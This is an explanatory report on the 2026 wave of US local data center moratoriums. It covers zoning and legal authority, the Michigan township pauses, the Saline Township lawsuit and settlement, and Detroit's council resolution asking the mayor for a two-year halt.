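# The wave of data center moratoriums in US towns and cities, March 2026

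## What a data center moratorium is and how the March 2026 wave began

Under a data center moratorium, a city, county, township or state temporarily stops accepting or approving applications for new data centers while it writes rules for them. In March 2026, councils and township boards across the United States passed or proposed moratoriums. In some places, such as Urbana, Ohio, a developer had already picked a site. Officials in others, such as Ypsilanti, Michigan, knew of no proposal and wanted rules in place before one came.

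### What developers want to build

A data center is a building or campus of computers that store and process data, together with their power supply and cooling. *What Michigan Local Governments Should Know About Data Centers* (2026), a University of Michigan guide from the Graham Sustainability Institute, applies the term even to a closet that holds a small firm's servers.

The disputes of 2026 are mostly about the largest data centers, called "hyperscale," a term with no settled definition. Great Plains Institute (2026) sets the minimum at 100 megawatts of electricity use, the Michigan guide at 5,000 servers, and the news site BridgeDetroit, reporting on Detroit's planners, at 250 acres of land. Anyone comparing two local rules has to check which measure each one uses.

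Power demand has changed the most. *The Physical Footprint of Artificial Intelligence* (Nichols, 2025), an American Planning Association guide, reports that older hyperscale sites connected to the grid at 20 to 50 megawatts, while utilities now receive requests for 300 to 1,000 megawatts for a single campus. A 300-megawatt site running around the clock uses about as much electricity in a year as 250,000 homes. The largest AI data center operating in November 2026 is run by Anthropic and Amazon in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that its computers alone can draw about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

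The buildings are also large, but they need few workers once finished. One hyperscale hall can cover 250,000 square feet, and a campus can exceed a million. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by that state's legislative auditor, cites industry representatives who said a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. Construction employs far more, up to about 1,500 people at one site, but each building takes only 12 to 18 months, according to GMU CARE's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026), a brief from George Mason University. Companies may also hire fewer people than they promise. Switch promised 103 jobs by the end of 2021 at its site in Gaines Township, Michigan, but in June 2025 46 people worked in its roughly 700,000 square feet, according to Anema's *Data Center Zoning Considerations* (2026), a talk given at a conference of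 township officials.

Oracle (2026), which has large AI campuses under construction, gives a much higher number, typically more than a thousand workers per site as operations grow. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Virginia figure. At one worker per 5,000 square feet, a thousand workers would need about five million square feet, and a few campuses are that big, including Meta's in Altoona, Iowa. For a single building, 50 workers is the safer guess.

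### Why older zoning codes have no category for them

A zoning code divides a community into districts and lists the uses allowed in each. American codes descend largely from a model law that the Commerce Department printed in the 1920s, and many still do not mention data centers. Officials in those places classify them under the most similar listed use, often warehousing or light industry. Cincinnati's staff treated data centers as self storage. Developers could therefore build one wherever the code allowed indoor storage, which included six districts and more than 22,000 parcels, as WVXU's *Cincinnati Council one step closer to regulating data centers in zoning code* (2026) reported.

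Data centers fit poorly into existing zoning categories. They are as bulky as warehouses and use as much power as heavy industry, but employ fewer people than either. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a working paper that draws on the texts of local pauses across the country, reports that a hyperscale building can draw up to 50 times as much power per square foot as a typical commercial building, and that its cooling equipment and generators produce 75 to 85 decibels of noise outdoors. The paper found that the reason local governments cited most often for a pause was that their codes had no suitable category for data centers. Yet 59 percent of the 348 texts it analyzed, some of which cover solar, wind or battery projects, do not define the use they halt.

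Some codes define data centers. Fairfax County, Virginia, defines one as a facility with large-scale computer systems that serve "off-site users" and requires a discretionary permit for any larger than 40,000 square feet in commercial districts or 80,000 in industrial ones, according to the American Planning Association's *Managing AI Build-Out in a Winner-Take-Most World*.

### How a project gets approved, and where a pause stops it

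A developer first looks for land near fast fiber-optic cable and a transmission line with spare capacity, with water available if the cooling system needs it. It favors places that offer tax breaks. A moratorium does not affect the purchase of the site, which is a private deal between the developer and the owner.

Zoning comes next. *Data Centers*, a set of slides for the Environmental Law Institute (McElfish, 2024), describes three possibilities. If the code makes data centers a permitted use in that district (planners also say "by right"), staff check the plans against written standards, and a project that meets them goes ahead. If the code makes them a special use, also called a conditional use or special exception, the developer needs a hearing and an approval, and officials can attach conditions. If the district does not allow data centers at all, the developer has to ask the council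 or board to rezone the land, which means changing the law.

Under by-right approval, Nichols warns, neighbors may learn of a 100-megawatt campus only when the bulldozers arrive. But Nichols does not think special permits fully solve the problem, because they add time and uncertainty and can repeat reviews that the utility already carries out. Nichols therefore prefers measurable limits stated in the code in advance, such as a cap on noise at the property line.

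The site plan comes after zoning and shows where the buildings stand, how far they sit from the lot line, how stormwater drains and where the backup generators go. The developer then needs permits to clear the land and to build, and finally a certificate of occupancy, which allows people to use the finished building.

Electricity contracts are handled separately from local land-use approval. In Michigan, the state Public Service Commission regulates the big power companies and can attach conditions when one of them seeks a special contract with a data center. According to the Graham Sustainability Institute, the commission cannot decide where the data center goes, approve its construction or issue its water permits. A township can hold up a site plan while the utility and the commission proceed with the contract. Utilities have also imposed their own pauses. AEP Ohio stopped taking new requests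 for very large connections in 2023 and resumed on revised terms in 2025.

A local moratorium pauses the middle of this sequence, from zoning to the last permit. In 2025, DeKalb County, Georgia, said that for 100 days it would not accept, grant or deny applications for rezonings, special land use permits, land disturbance permits, building permits, business licenses or certificates of occupancy, according to Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*. Because the list includes certificates of occupancy, the moratorium could, as written, apply to a project already under construction. Existing data centers that operated lawfully could continue. A similar moratorium in Lexington, Kentucky, in June 2026 covered permits, development plans and zone changes, according to the City of Lexington's *Data Centers in Lexington*.

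Moratoriums also differ in which other projects they exempt. Madison, Wisconsin, halted only data centers and telecommunications centers above 10,000 square feet and exempted those that support an existing business or sit inside a laboratory, according to Government Technology's *Madison, Wis., Joins Other Local Govts. in Data Center Pause*. Mattoon, Illinois, set its threshold at 21,780 square feet, about half an acre, according to the City of Mattoon's *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Bommarito found no exemptions in 77 percent of the texts. Omitting exemptions is risky because a developer may have a vested right, meaning a legal right to finish a project under the rules in force when it applied or began to build.

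According to Bommarito, a true moratorium must be temporary, belong to an active planning effort and address concerns that the government has identified. Without a time limit, it is effectively a permanent ban. Among the texts that gave a length, the median was 365 days. A council can also slow data center projects without stopping them. In February 2026, Cincinnati kept accepting applications but sent each one to the planning commission for an extra review, initially for three months, with the option of nine more.

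### Who has the power to order one

A moratorium's legal form can determine whether it is valid. An ordinance is a binding local law, while a resolution is a formal statement or decision of a council. In many states a resolution cannot suspend a zoning law, because a zoning code is itself an ordinance and only an act of equal rank can set it aside. Lawyers call this the equal dignity rule. A South Carolina appeals court applied it in 1993 to strike down a pause on building permits that a city council had adopted by a simple motion. But Georgia's supreme court held in 2001 that a truly temporary pause needs no ordinance, which is why Georgia's counties usually act by resolution.

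On the evening of March 3, 2026, Ypsilanti's council passed an emergency ordinance for its legal force and a 365-day resolution to show the administration which direction the council wanted to take, according to *City of Ypsilanti passes data center moratorium* (Meerschaert, 2026). The city charter limits an emergency ordinance to 60 days, though the council can renew it. Detroit's council passed only a resolution, which left the decision with Mayor Mary Sheffield. The draft, *Resolution Urging Administration to Implement a Moratorium on Data Centers* (Whitaker, 2026), asks her to enact a two-year pause and city departments to issue no new permits in the meantime.

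Urbana's measure is harder to classify. Its council voted to impose a 12-month pause, and Springfield News-Sun's *Urbana neighbors, Cedar Bog advocates push back against data center* describes the measure as a resolution. The council plainly meant the pause to be binding, but a developer's lawyer would first look at whether a resolution is enough to make it so.

A local government's power to pass a moratorium also depends on what type of government it is. Under home rule, it may act unless the state forbids it. Under Dillon's Rule, named for the Iowa judge who set it out in 1868, it has only the powers the state expressly grants, those the grants necessarily imply, and those essential to its purposes. Courts resolve doubts against the locality. About 31 states apply some form of Dillon's Rule, but many treat different kinds of local government differently. Michigan and Ohio give cities home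 rule but give townships narrower powers under state statutes. A Michigan city can therefore base a moratorium on the state constitution, while a neighboring township must rely on the state's zoning act and follow its procedures. Anema told the townships that Michigan law does not expressly authorize development moratoriums, though courts have accepted them in limited circumstances.

Counties can have even less power. Texas counties generally have no zoning authority. In Virginia, a strict Dillon's Rule state, the supreme court held in 1975 that Fairfax County could not freeze development applications. Loudoun County, the largest data center market in the world, therefore concluded that it could not order a blanket pause. In March 2025 its board instead ended by-right approval and required a special exception for new projects, but exempted applications filed before mid-February.

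A few states regulate moratoriums by statute. California lets a city adopt an urgent moratorium for 45 days and extend it to a total of two years. North Carolina requires written findings on the problem, the approvals affected, the end date and the work the government will do in the meantime. A state can also take this power away from local governments, which lawyers call preemption, as West Virginia did for data centers in 2025. The US Constitution limits moratoriums in every state, chiefly by protecting private property.

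### From Georgia and Indiana to March 2026

Pauses on data centers were rare before 2025. Marshall County adopted Indiana's first in February 2025, a two-year pause that also covered large solar farms, battery storage and carbon capture. Douglas County, west of Atlanta, followed with a 90-day pause in March, and Coweta County adopted a 180-day pause in May. About 1,750 Coweta residents signed a petition against "Project Sail", a data center campus of roughly 830 acres with a reported cost of about $17 billion. DeKalb County's 100-day pause began in July, and the county has since extended it several times. Troup County, Georgia, adopted a 90-day pause in response to a proposed $9.7 billion project that would draw nearly 600 megawatts.

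Local governments in other states also adopted moratoriums during the year. Clarke County, Iowa, stopped construction in June with no fixed end date, and St. Charles, Missouri, halted projects for a year in August. Pittsfield and Howell townships began Michigan's series of pauses in November.

By then a national campaign had started. In October 2025, the environmental group Food & Water Watch called for a nationwide halt to data center approvals and construction. On December 8 it sent Congress a letter signed by more than 230 organizations, including Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and Physicians for Social Responsibility, according to its *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025). The signers objected to the industry's use of energy and water and to rising electricity prices. The letter, *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), also named harms from AI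 that towns cannot address through zoning, such as lost jobs and social instability. There is also a practical argument for acting nationally, because a local pause can push a project into a neighboring district with weaker protections, as AI Now Institute's advocacy guide *Bans and Moratoriums* warns.

This campaign probably did not start the wave. County boards in Georgia and Indiana had acted more than six months before Food & Water Watch took up the cause, and Bommarito traces each regional cluster of pauses to particular large proposals nearby. A developer's plan usually prompted the pause, though the campaign probably gave residents a ready-made demand and some shared arguments.

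The pace picked up after New Year. Harvey County, Kansas, voted on January 13 for a pause that lasts through the end of 2028. Madison's council unanimously approved its one-year halt, although the local Chamber of Commerce objected that a year was too long and would hurt the city's technology businesses. Eagan, Minnesota, adopted a one-year ordinance on February 17. Bommarito's inventory, which includes a few pauses on other kinds of infrastructure, has more entries for the first four months of 2026 than for all of 2025.

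In March the question also came up in Monterey Park, California; Boone, North Carolina; Baltimore; and Tulsa, Oklahoma. Other decisions that month differed widely in legal force:

- March 3, Ypsilanti, Michigan: a binding 60-day emergency ordinance, with a 365-day resolution as guidance for the administration.
- March 3, Urbana, Ohio: a 12-month pause, which the council passed 6 to 1, WVXU (2026) reported; binding in intent, though a resolution in form.
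- March 17, Detroit: an advisory request for a two-year halt on permits, with the date from Michigan Public's *Detroit City Council asks mayor to consider data center moratorium* (2026) and the 6-to-2 count from The Metro's *Detroit hits pause on data centers* (2026).
- March 25, US Senate: a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders to halt new construction nationwide, only proposed, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*.

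## Michigan: dozens of townships and small cities

Michigan had one of the densest clusters of local moratoriums in the country. WKAR's *Michigan Data Center Tracker* (2026) counted at least 27 communities with moratoriums at the end of February 2026. By June there were at least 52, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan communities are hitting pause on data centers. The clock is ticking*. In May the moratoriums covered more than 1,500 square miles, according to an MLive count cited in WKAR's *Meridian Township is officially putting a pause on any data centers* (2026). That is under 3 percent of Michigan's land.

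A University of Michigan survey of local officials, which ran from March 30 to June 9, gives a much higher figure. In CLOSUP's *Does jurisdiction have a moratorium*, 39 percent reported a moratorium and another 33 percent were considering one. Michigan has more than 1,800 local governments, so 39 percent would be about 700, but the question probably went only to places where data centers had already been discussed.

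### Why so many places acted at once

Michigan offers developers a cool climate, plentiful fresh water and a recent sales tax exemption. The Citizens Research Council's *Local Government Considerations in Hyperscale Data Center Development* (2026) attributes the data center boom to the state's tax policy, which left local governments to evaluate and negotiate each project. By August 2026, developers had proposed about two dozen hyperscale sites, according to the news site Bridge Michigan.

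Few small communities had rules for data centers, and Sterling Heights was still using zoning from 1978. Shanna Draheim of the Michigan Municipal League, an association of cities and villages, told Bridge Michigan that it was fine to "pump the brakes" and work out which questions to ask.

The first hyperscale project to win approval, a campus in Saline Township near Ann Arbor, is to draw 1,383 megawatts. According to WKAR, that is about a quarter of the current load of DTE, the region's electric utility, or the electricity use of roughly 1.1 million homes.

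Many of the early pauses were in communities close to Saline. *Michigan Moratoria* (2026), an inventory of local measures, lists Manchester Township in October 2025, Pittsfield Township in November, and the city of Saline and the townships of Sylvan, Lodi and York in January and February. All six are in the same county as the campus. Clark Township, in the Upper Peninsula, had acted in June 2025 for a different reason, a dispute over noise from a bitcoin mine in a neighboring township.

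Howell Township faced a data center proposal for more than 1,000 acres of mostly vacant farmland. Its board unanimously adopted a six-month pause on November 20, 2025, as Mathews (2025) reported in *Data Center Moratorium Enacted In Howell Township*. Opponents were unhappy with an exception that they thought defeated the pause's purpose, and with nondisclosure agreements that township officials had signed, according to The Livingston Post's *Howell Township board passes six-month moratorium, but not what opponents wanted* (2025). The developer withdrew in December. The pause may have contributed, but opponents were also preparing a referendum petition, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

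### The Saline Township dispute

Saline Township has about 2,300 residents and several family farms. In 2025 the developer Related Digital asked it to rezone 575 acres of farmland for a data center. The township board voted 4 to 1 against the request on September 10. Two days later the landowners and a company affiliated with the developer sued, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*.

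The suit alleged exclusionary zoning, meaning that the township had unreasonably shut out a legitimate use of land. Saline's code had an industrial district that would allow a data center, but no land in the township was zoned that way, and the future land use map set none aside. The developer's lawyers called the district "mere window dressing." Tim Bruneau, a resident, called the lawsuit "bullying" by a multibillion-dollar corporation, Planet Detroit (2025) reported.

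Fred Lucas, the township's attorney, told residents that the township could fight or settle. He warned that the plaintiffs might add a claim for money damages, and mentioned a northern Michigan township that had recently lost a zoning dispute and owed $50 million, according to Planet Detroit. He called such an outcome rare, but the same sum would have come to about $22,000 per resident in Saline.

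In October, after more than two hours in closed session, the board voted 4 to 1 to settle. Supervisor James Marion, who voted no, said most of the township opposed the project. On October 15, the two sides filed a consent judgment, a settlement that becomes a court order. It lets the developer build on 250 acres and keeps the rest of the site undeveloped or in farming. The developer also agreed to restore the land if the data center closes.

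The township also got one-time payments totaling $14 million: $8 million for area fire services, $4 million for farmland preservation and $2 million for a community fund, according to Planet Detroit. Inside Climate News also reports yearly payments of at least $1.6 million to the township and $8 million to local schools. Saline Summit's *Saline Township Major Data Center Project to Proceed* reported that Related Digital promised the construction jobs would be union.

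A nearby landowner, Kathryn Haushalter, tried to reopen the case in early 2026, arguing that the board had broken the state's open meetings law by settling without voting in public. A judge denied the motion, Planet Detroit reported, and the $7 billion project for Oracle and OpenAI went ahead.

### Why a township cannot simply say no

Because Saline settled, no court decided whether its zoning was exclusionary. Section 207 of the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Zoning Enabling Act* (2006) contains the rule against exclusionary zoning. A zoning ordinance or decision may not have the effect of totally prohibiting a land use if there is a "demonstrated need" for it in the community or the surrounding area, unless the community has no appropriate location for the use or the use is unlawful.

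Need is the hardest part to establish for data centers. A gravel pit mostly serves nearby builders, but a data center can serve users anywhere, so it is unclear what would prove that a farming township needs one. According to The Sun Times News, David Landry, another lawyer for Saline Township, told residents that the plaintiffs had offered evidence of need and that the surrounding area might include all of Washtenaw County. A large area makes it easier for a developer to show need. It could also help the next township that a developer sues, which might argue that the Saline campus has already met the county's need.

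Catherine Mullhaupt of the Michigan Townships Association told Michigan Public that most officials start by asking "can't we just say no?" They can't, but they can confine data centers to certain districts, require a special use permit, and limit noise or water use. *Google wins zoning approval for huge data center near Detroit airport* (Smotrich-Barr, 2026) explains that a zoning board has to approve any project that meets those rules. Officials therefore want the rules in place before an application arrives.

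Michigan law requires a moratorium's length to be reasonable for the work it covers. Christopher Patterson, a lawyer who advises municipalities, told Michigan Public that courts have generally accepted six months to a year, but he thought that might be too short. A community first checks its master plan, which sets out its long-term goals for land, then studies water, power and noise before drafting the zoning text.

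### The March votes

Trustees in Lyon Township, northwest of Detroit, voted on March 2 for a six-month pause that would end on September 8, after nearly three hours of public comment. They planned to change the zoning rules on land, water and energy use, according to *Lyon Twp Board Enacts Six-Month Moratorium on New Data Center Projects* (Rajkovic, 2026). One trustee called it "optimistic" to think the work would fit into six months.

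Many residents had come because of Project Flex, a plan by the developer Verrus for six buildings totaling 1.8 million square feet on 172 acres. The pause was unlikely to affect the project because it applied only to new applications, and the planning commission had unanimously given the site plan conditional approval in September 2025. The developer said its plan was already an allowed use for the site and needed no variances, so the planning commission had handled it. Some residents started a recall petition against the township board. Trustee Lise Blades replied that board members cannot vote on projects that never come before them, as WHMI's *Oakland County Election Commission Approves Recall Petition Language For Lyon Township Board* reported.

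Gibraltar, a small city south of Detroit, began a one-year pause on March 9. The company Raeden had proposed a 100-megawatt data center at a former steel plant there, according to *New data center legislation roundup, April 2026* (Thompson and Richesin, 2026). Some critics of rural projects would rather see data centers on old industrial land. Michael Homier, a lawyer for Michigan municipalities, told Michigan Public that such sites could suit data centers better than farmland. Gibraltar's pause suggests that moving projects off farmland will not end the opposition.

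Waterford Township adopted a six-month pause on March 23, with an option to extend it. The minutes named no project. The township's zoning predates large data centers, so the board asked staff and the planning commission to study where to allow them, how far to separate them from other uses, and how to handle noise, water, utilities, fuel storage and building size.

Wixom followed with its own six-month moratorium on March 24. Its council had asked planners in November 2025, four months earlier, to review the rules for large data centers, according to the City of Wixom's *Data Center Moratorium & Ordinance*. By the end of June, the city had drafted an ordinance and held a public hearing on it, which was faster than most communities.

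### One ordinance, clause by clause

Marengo Township, in Calhoun County, adopted its data center moratorium by a vote of 5 to 0 on February 24 and published it on March 6. The *Ordinance Establishing Data Center Moratorium* (2026) has seven short sections after a list of reasons.

The township gives the kind of reasons a court would look for: its zoning ordinance neither defines data centers nor regulates anything similar, data centers use water and energy and make noise, and the township expects a study of suitable rules to take several months. But the text does not say who will do the study or when it is due. A developer could use that omission to argue that the township isn't actively planning.

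Section 2 defines a data center as a facility "used primarily for" storing, managing, processing and transmitting digital data, including any generators, cooling equipment and substations that support it. The definition sets no minimum size, so the pause covers a small commercial server building as well as a hyperscale campus, although the word "primarily" should exempt an office with a server room.

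Section 3 halts the permitting, consideration, approval, location, construction and installation of data centers for one year or until the township adopts regulations. Halting "consideration" means the township will not review applications. The section makes no exception for construction of approved projects, so it could conflict with a vested right if any developer in the township held one. The board can extend the pause by resolution, and the text does not limit how often or for how long.

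Sections 4 and 5 are routine. They keep the rest of the ordinance in force if a court strikes down one part, and they repeal conflicting local laws.

Section 6 allows waivers only after the board has extended the pause beyond the first year. A landowner must then show "immediate and irreparable harm" at a public hearing, and the board may still refuse. Big Rapids Township, which acted a day before Marengo, also allows waivers only during extensions beyond 12 months. Section 7 puts the ordinance into effect on publication.

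### Mason: new zoning, then a repeal

Mason, a small city south of Lansing, finished its rules much faster than most. Its council began a pause on January 6, 2026, and lifted it on February 3 after creating a Technology Innovation zoning district for data centers.

Residents thought the new rules were too weak, and their petition suspended the ordinance. On March 17 the council voted 4 to 2 to repeal it so that it could write stricter rules. At the end of April, Mason had neither a pause nor a replacement ordinance, even though developers had reportedly asked about hyperscale sites in the area. The council could have avoided this gap by keeping the pause in force until the petition deadline had passed.

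### Ypsilanti Township: water first, then electricity

The University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory planned a $1.2 billion computing center in Ypsilanti Township, which has a separate government from the city of Ypsilanti. Public universities in Michigan are exempt from local zoning, so the township could not stop the project with an ordinary moratorium.

On March 4, the day after the city's pause, local campaigners wrote in Action Network's *Ypsi Township needs a moratorium like Ypsi City* that if the township could not regulate the university, it could deny DTE permits for the electrical equipment the center needed. The township did not adopt that idea right away, but on March 31 its board passed a resolution opposing the center anywhere in the township. Among other reasons, the board cited its fear that Los Alamos's nuclear weapons research would make the site a target.

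On April 15 the board asked the Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority, which supplies water and sewer service to several communities, to stop serving such projects. The authority agreed on April 22 and refused new commitments for 12 months, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan utility OKs 12-month ban on supplying water for data centers* (2026). The refusal covers hyperscale and mid-size data centers and "high-performance computational centers," a term that matters because the university says its facility is not a data center. In the meantime the authority is to study its water and sewer capacity, the cost to other ratepayers and the environmental effects, Planet Detroit (2026) reported.

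Township Supervisor Brenda Stumbo, who also sits on the authority's board, said two large data centers could use up its capacity. That seems overstated, given the published figures. The university's center could use up to 500,000 gallons a day and a project in neighboring Augusta Township about 1 million, which together is about a third of the 4 to 5 million gallons a day that the authority estimates its wastewater plant has to spare. However, the authority's last wastewater plan dates from 2018, so there is good reason to do the study. The university called the refusal "discriminatory" and threatened legal action, according to 404 Media's *Township Fights Nuclear Weapons Data Center By Passing a Moratorium*.

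In August the university chose a wooded site near the Huron River. A week later, on August 18, the township board unanimously approved a 180-day pause on major electrical infrastructure, much as the campaigners had proposed in March. WEMU's *Ypsilanti Township passes moratorium on new major electric infrastructure* (2026) reported that the center needs a 110-megawatt substation, which would match the entire township's current power use. The township planned to study where substations should go, how close they may be to homes and parks, and what noise and light they produce. It left electricity rates to the state. DTE said it must serve everyone in the township and was reviewing the measure.

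The university and the Detroit Regional Chamber, a business group, say the center will bring 200 well-paid jobs and raise the region's standing. The developer in Augusta had paused its project by August.

### The case for building

Construction work is the strongest economic argument for the projects. A guest commentary in Bridge Michigan argued that AI is eliminating entry-level office jobs, while data center construction could employ thousands of young workers, many of them local apprentices. It opposed the statewide halt proposed by some legislators but agreed that residents deserve clear answers about power, water and noise. But the Citizens Research Council's *Data Centers in Michigan* (2026) calls the economic benefits "modest." The host community can still benefit financially, because it collects property tax and can negotiate payments, as Saline did.

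Verrus made that offer in Lyon Township. It projected more than $300 million in tax revenue from Project Flex and proposed another $10 million for infrastructure, public safety and education. Jeff Bladen, its head of energy and policy, said the design could not use the amounts of water that people feared and offered to discuss a binding limit, according to WHMI's *Project Flex Developer to Go Back Before Lyon Township Planners in September*. Craig Kreutzberg, who organizes opponents there, wants data centers miles from homes. CBS News' *Residents push back against proposed data center in Lyon Township, Michigan* quotes another resident, Nancy Hopkins, about a neighbor who had been trying to sell a house since December.

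Some officials also opposed pauses. In Lansing, which adopted a six-month pause in July, Councilmember Jeremy Garza voted no and asked why the city was singling out data centers when other companies also cause noise and water problems. Councilmember Trini Pehlivanoglu, who wanted the rules first, said, "I prefer to not build the plane while I'm flying it" (Michigan Public, *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium*, 2026). Lowell Township, where Microsoft had proposed a data center, rejected a pause 5 to 2 in May but formed a committee to draft rules.

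In a poll for the Detroit Regional Chamber, Michigan voters opposed data centers in their own region by 48.7 to 41.3 percent. Large majorities said certain protections would be crucial before they would consider one within 25 miles of home: guarantees that other customers' electricity rates would not rise, closed-loop cooling, and no nondisclosure agreements for officials.

### What happened as the pauses ran out

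Several communities had not finished writing their rules when their first pause ended, so they extended it. East Lansing did so in August, and Mayor Erik Altmann said the city would propose strict zoning from the start to avoid the backlash seen nearby (Roth, 2026, *East Lansing extends data center moratorium as it plans zoning changes*). Genoa Township added six months. On November 24, the board of Oshtemo Township, near Kalamazoo, gave preliminary approval to an extension through the end of 2027 and scheduled the final vote for December 8 (Public Media Network, 2026, *Oshtemo Township Moves to Extend Data Center and Energy Storage Moratoriums*).

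The draft rules varied a lot. Williamstown Township's draft *Data Center Regulations* (2026) would require special land use approval for hyperscale sites. Springfield Township discussed a similar rule, with small data centers allowed by right in some districts. Clark Township's draft would reportedly ban commercial and hyperscale data centers and allow only small ones that serve another use on the same site. That draft could test section 207. It would not be a total prohibition if a court treats all data centers as one land use, but it would be if hyperscale data centers count as a separate use, and the case would then depend on need and on whether the township has a suitable site.

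Developers with smaller projects had to wait too. In July a company asked Wixom for a waiver, comparing its design to a Tesla and older data centers to a Mack truck. The council unanimously refused after four hours of discussion, with two months of the pause left, according to WHMI's *Wixom City Council Denies Request for Waiver to Data Center Moratorium*. In August, Garfield Township, near Traverse City, stopped a small project that would have used closed-loop cooling in an existing industrial building. *Garfield Township Issues Moratorium on Data Centers* (Milligan, 2026) reports that the trustees had first adopted a formal procedure for moratoriums because Supervisor Joe McManus believed hasty ones were losing in court.

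The biggest projects kept advancing. On October 14, Van Buren Township's planning commission voted 5 to 1 to approve the final site plan for a 1-gigawatt Google data center near Detroit's airport. Google already had a 20-year power contract and its wetland permits, and expects to start drawing power by late 2027, according to *Township vote paves way for Michigan’s second hyperscale data center* (House, 2026). Some commissioners praised Google for agreeing to limit noise, while neighbors complained that construction was already causing noise and dust. In Lyon Township, Verrus submitted a revised plan for Project Flex, which planners were due to consider again on September 14.

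In Saline Township, construction of the data center was well under way by June 2026. Officials were handling complaints about truck routes and lighting and had asked for more frequent groundwater data. On June 10 the board adopted a one-year moratorium on industrial development, which the township clerk did not expect to affect the data center, according to The Sun Times News' *Saline Township Approves Industrial Moratorium as Data Center Work Continues* (2026). Other townships were still adopting their first pauses in November, including Richland, near Kalamazoo, and Alpena, on Lake Huron.

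## Detroit: a council asks its mayor for a two-year halt

Detroit's council voted 6 to 2 on March 17, 2026, for a nonbinding resolution by Council Member Scott Benson that urges Mayor Mary Sheffield to halt data center permits for two years. Many of the townships around Detroit also took up data centers that month. By September Sheffield had not adopted the pause, but her administration was holding back permits for new stand-alone data centers while planners drafted the zoning rules that Benson wants in place by the end of the year.

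### What the resolution asks for

City staff were discussing a pause before the council voted. In February the building department called a meeting of several departments, which ended with a recommendation to seek a moratorium, BridgeDetroit reported. The planning commission, which drafts zoning rules for the council, took up the subject on March 5. The staff's slides, Detroit City Planning Commission's *Data Center Regulation* (2026), note that Detroit's zoning ordinance does not specifically address data centers and describe moratoriums as pauses of two to six months. The commission voted to request a one-year moratorium, according to Govly's *March 5, 2026* (2026), an automated summary of the meeting.

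Benson asked for a two-year halt, and the council's research staff, the Legislative Policy Division under David Whitaker, wrote the text for him. In the draft, the two years are meant to give the city time for a "comprehensive study" of best practices on power grid stability, water consumption, noise, and economic impact versus land use. It does not name anyone to do the study, set a due date or provide money for it.

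The requested pause applies to "any Data Centers" in the city, with no minimum size and no exemptions. The draft takes its definition of a data center from Quest Technology Management, an information technology company. The definition covers any physical facility that houses servers, storage and networking equipment. Read literally, it could include a hospital's computer building as well as a commercial data center.

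The request was not binding, so Sheffield could decline it or not answer. Her spokesman, John Roach, said she would "fully vet the request" once she had an official copy.

### The argument over two years

The two members who voted no, Council President James Tate Jr. and President Pro Tem Coleman Young II, objected to the length of the pause. Tate thought six months to a year would be enough for the research. He also wanted to send the resolution back to a subcommittee, or postpone the vote, because the council had not discussed data centers in enough detail for the public to follow its reasons. Young said anyone could get the information from ChatGPT "in two minutes," Michigan Public reported. An attempt to shorten the pause to one year failed, according to Axios' *City Chatter*. The ninth member, Angela Whitfield-Calloway, was absent.

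Benson described himself as "neither pro nor con" on data centers and said he wanted rules in place so that the city would not have to guess when a developer applied. Denzel McCampbell defended the full two years, saying that residents were already struggling to afford their utility bills and he did not want to add to the burden. Latisha Johnson and Gabriela Santiago-Romero also supported the pause, and they and McCampbell questioned how many lasting jobs the facilities would create.

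Tate had a point about the length. Within a month of the vote, Benson himself set a deadline of December 31 for the new zoning rules, and the planning commission's director, Marcell Todd, said that nine months would be ample. If they were right, the city needed less than half the time the council had requested. The resolution has no provision for ending the pause early once the rules are ready.

### Two east side sites

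Johnson was partly concerned about her own district, District 4 on the east side. She told her colleagues that a data center was among the projects pitched for a property on Shoemaker Street, near Interstate 94. The city owns the 14.4-acre site, and its request for proposals lists technology and artificial intelligence as a possible use. By July the data center proposal was no longer under consideration, according to Erin Stanley, a policy analyst in Johnson's office. It isn't clear whether the council's vote played a part.

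The other site is the Packard Plant, a huge former car factory. In *Environmental groups call for Detroit data center moratorium as city develops ordinance*, an article for Planet Detroit, Allnutt (2026) reported that a data center developer had evaluated the site. The developer was Google, which was looking for a site for the 1-gigawatt campus it now plans in Van Buren Township. Google told state environmental regulators that the 38 acres at Packard could not hold the buildings and infrastructure. In December 2025, the previous mayor, Mike Duggan, had announced a different plan for 28 of those acres, with an indoor skate park, affordable housing and a large industrial building. Sheffield's administration ended that plan in February.

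Todd says Detroit has no room for hyperscale data centers, which by his measure start at 250 acres. The Packard site is about 15 percent of that size and the Shoemaker site about 6 percent. DTE indicated that the city also lacks the 345-kilovolt transmission lines such a campus needs, according to an August 5 planning commission report that Planet Detroit described. The report allowed one hypothetical exception, a campus with its own nuclear or natural gas plant. Eden Bloom, an environmental advocate affiliated with the social justice group Detroit People's Platform, worries that on-site generation could bring more pollution to the city.

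But Todd's conclusion depends on measuring in acres. The commission's March slides used 5,000 servers instead, which a single building can hold, so by that measure even the Shoemaker site might be large enough.

Detroit is more likely to attract smaller data centers than hyperscale ones. Julie Jozwiak of DTE said in April that none of the proposals for the city so far had been hyperscale. Some small facilities already operate there. Todd says these may include telephone switching stations, utility substations and the computer rooms of large companies, but in early July the city still had no definitive list. Older sites are hard to find in the records because the city probably classified them as something else. According to BridgeDetroit (2026), planners need to know what exists before they can set sensible thresholds, but they can't count facilities until they have a definition.

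### Benson's working group

Without waiting for the mayor, Benson convened a working group on April 10 to advise on the zoning rules. It included city officials, utility representatives, unions, technology companies and environmental advocates. *Detroit is trying to write the rules before Big Tech moves in* (Vincent, 2026) gives the group's deadline as December 31.

At the first meeting, DTE's representatives argued for moving quickly. Jozwiak warned that other cities, such as neighboring Southfield, would "gladly take the business," but she also saw value in evaluating protections first. Her colleague Daniel Mahoney said that DTE could not shift the costs of data centers onto existing customers, and that large new customers make the company's investments more affordable for everyone. BridgeDetroit reported that he put the Saline Township campus's benefit to DTE's customers at $300 million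 a year, which is the utility's own figure.

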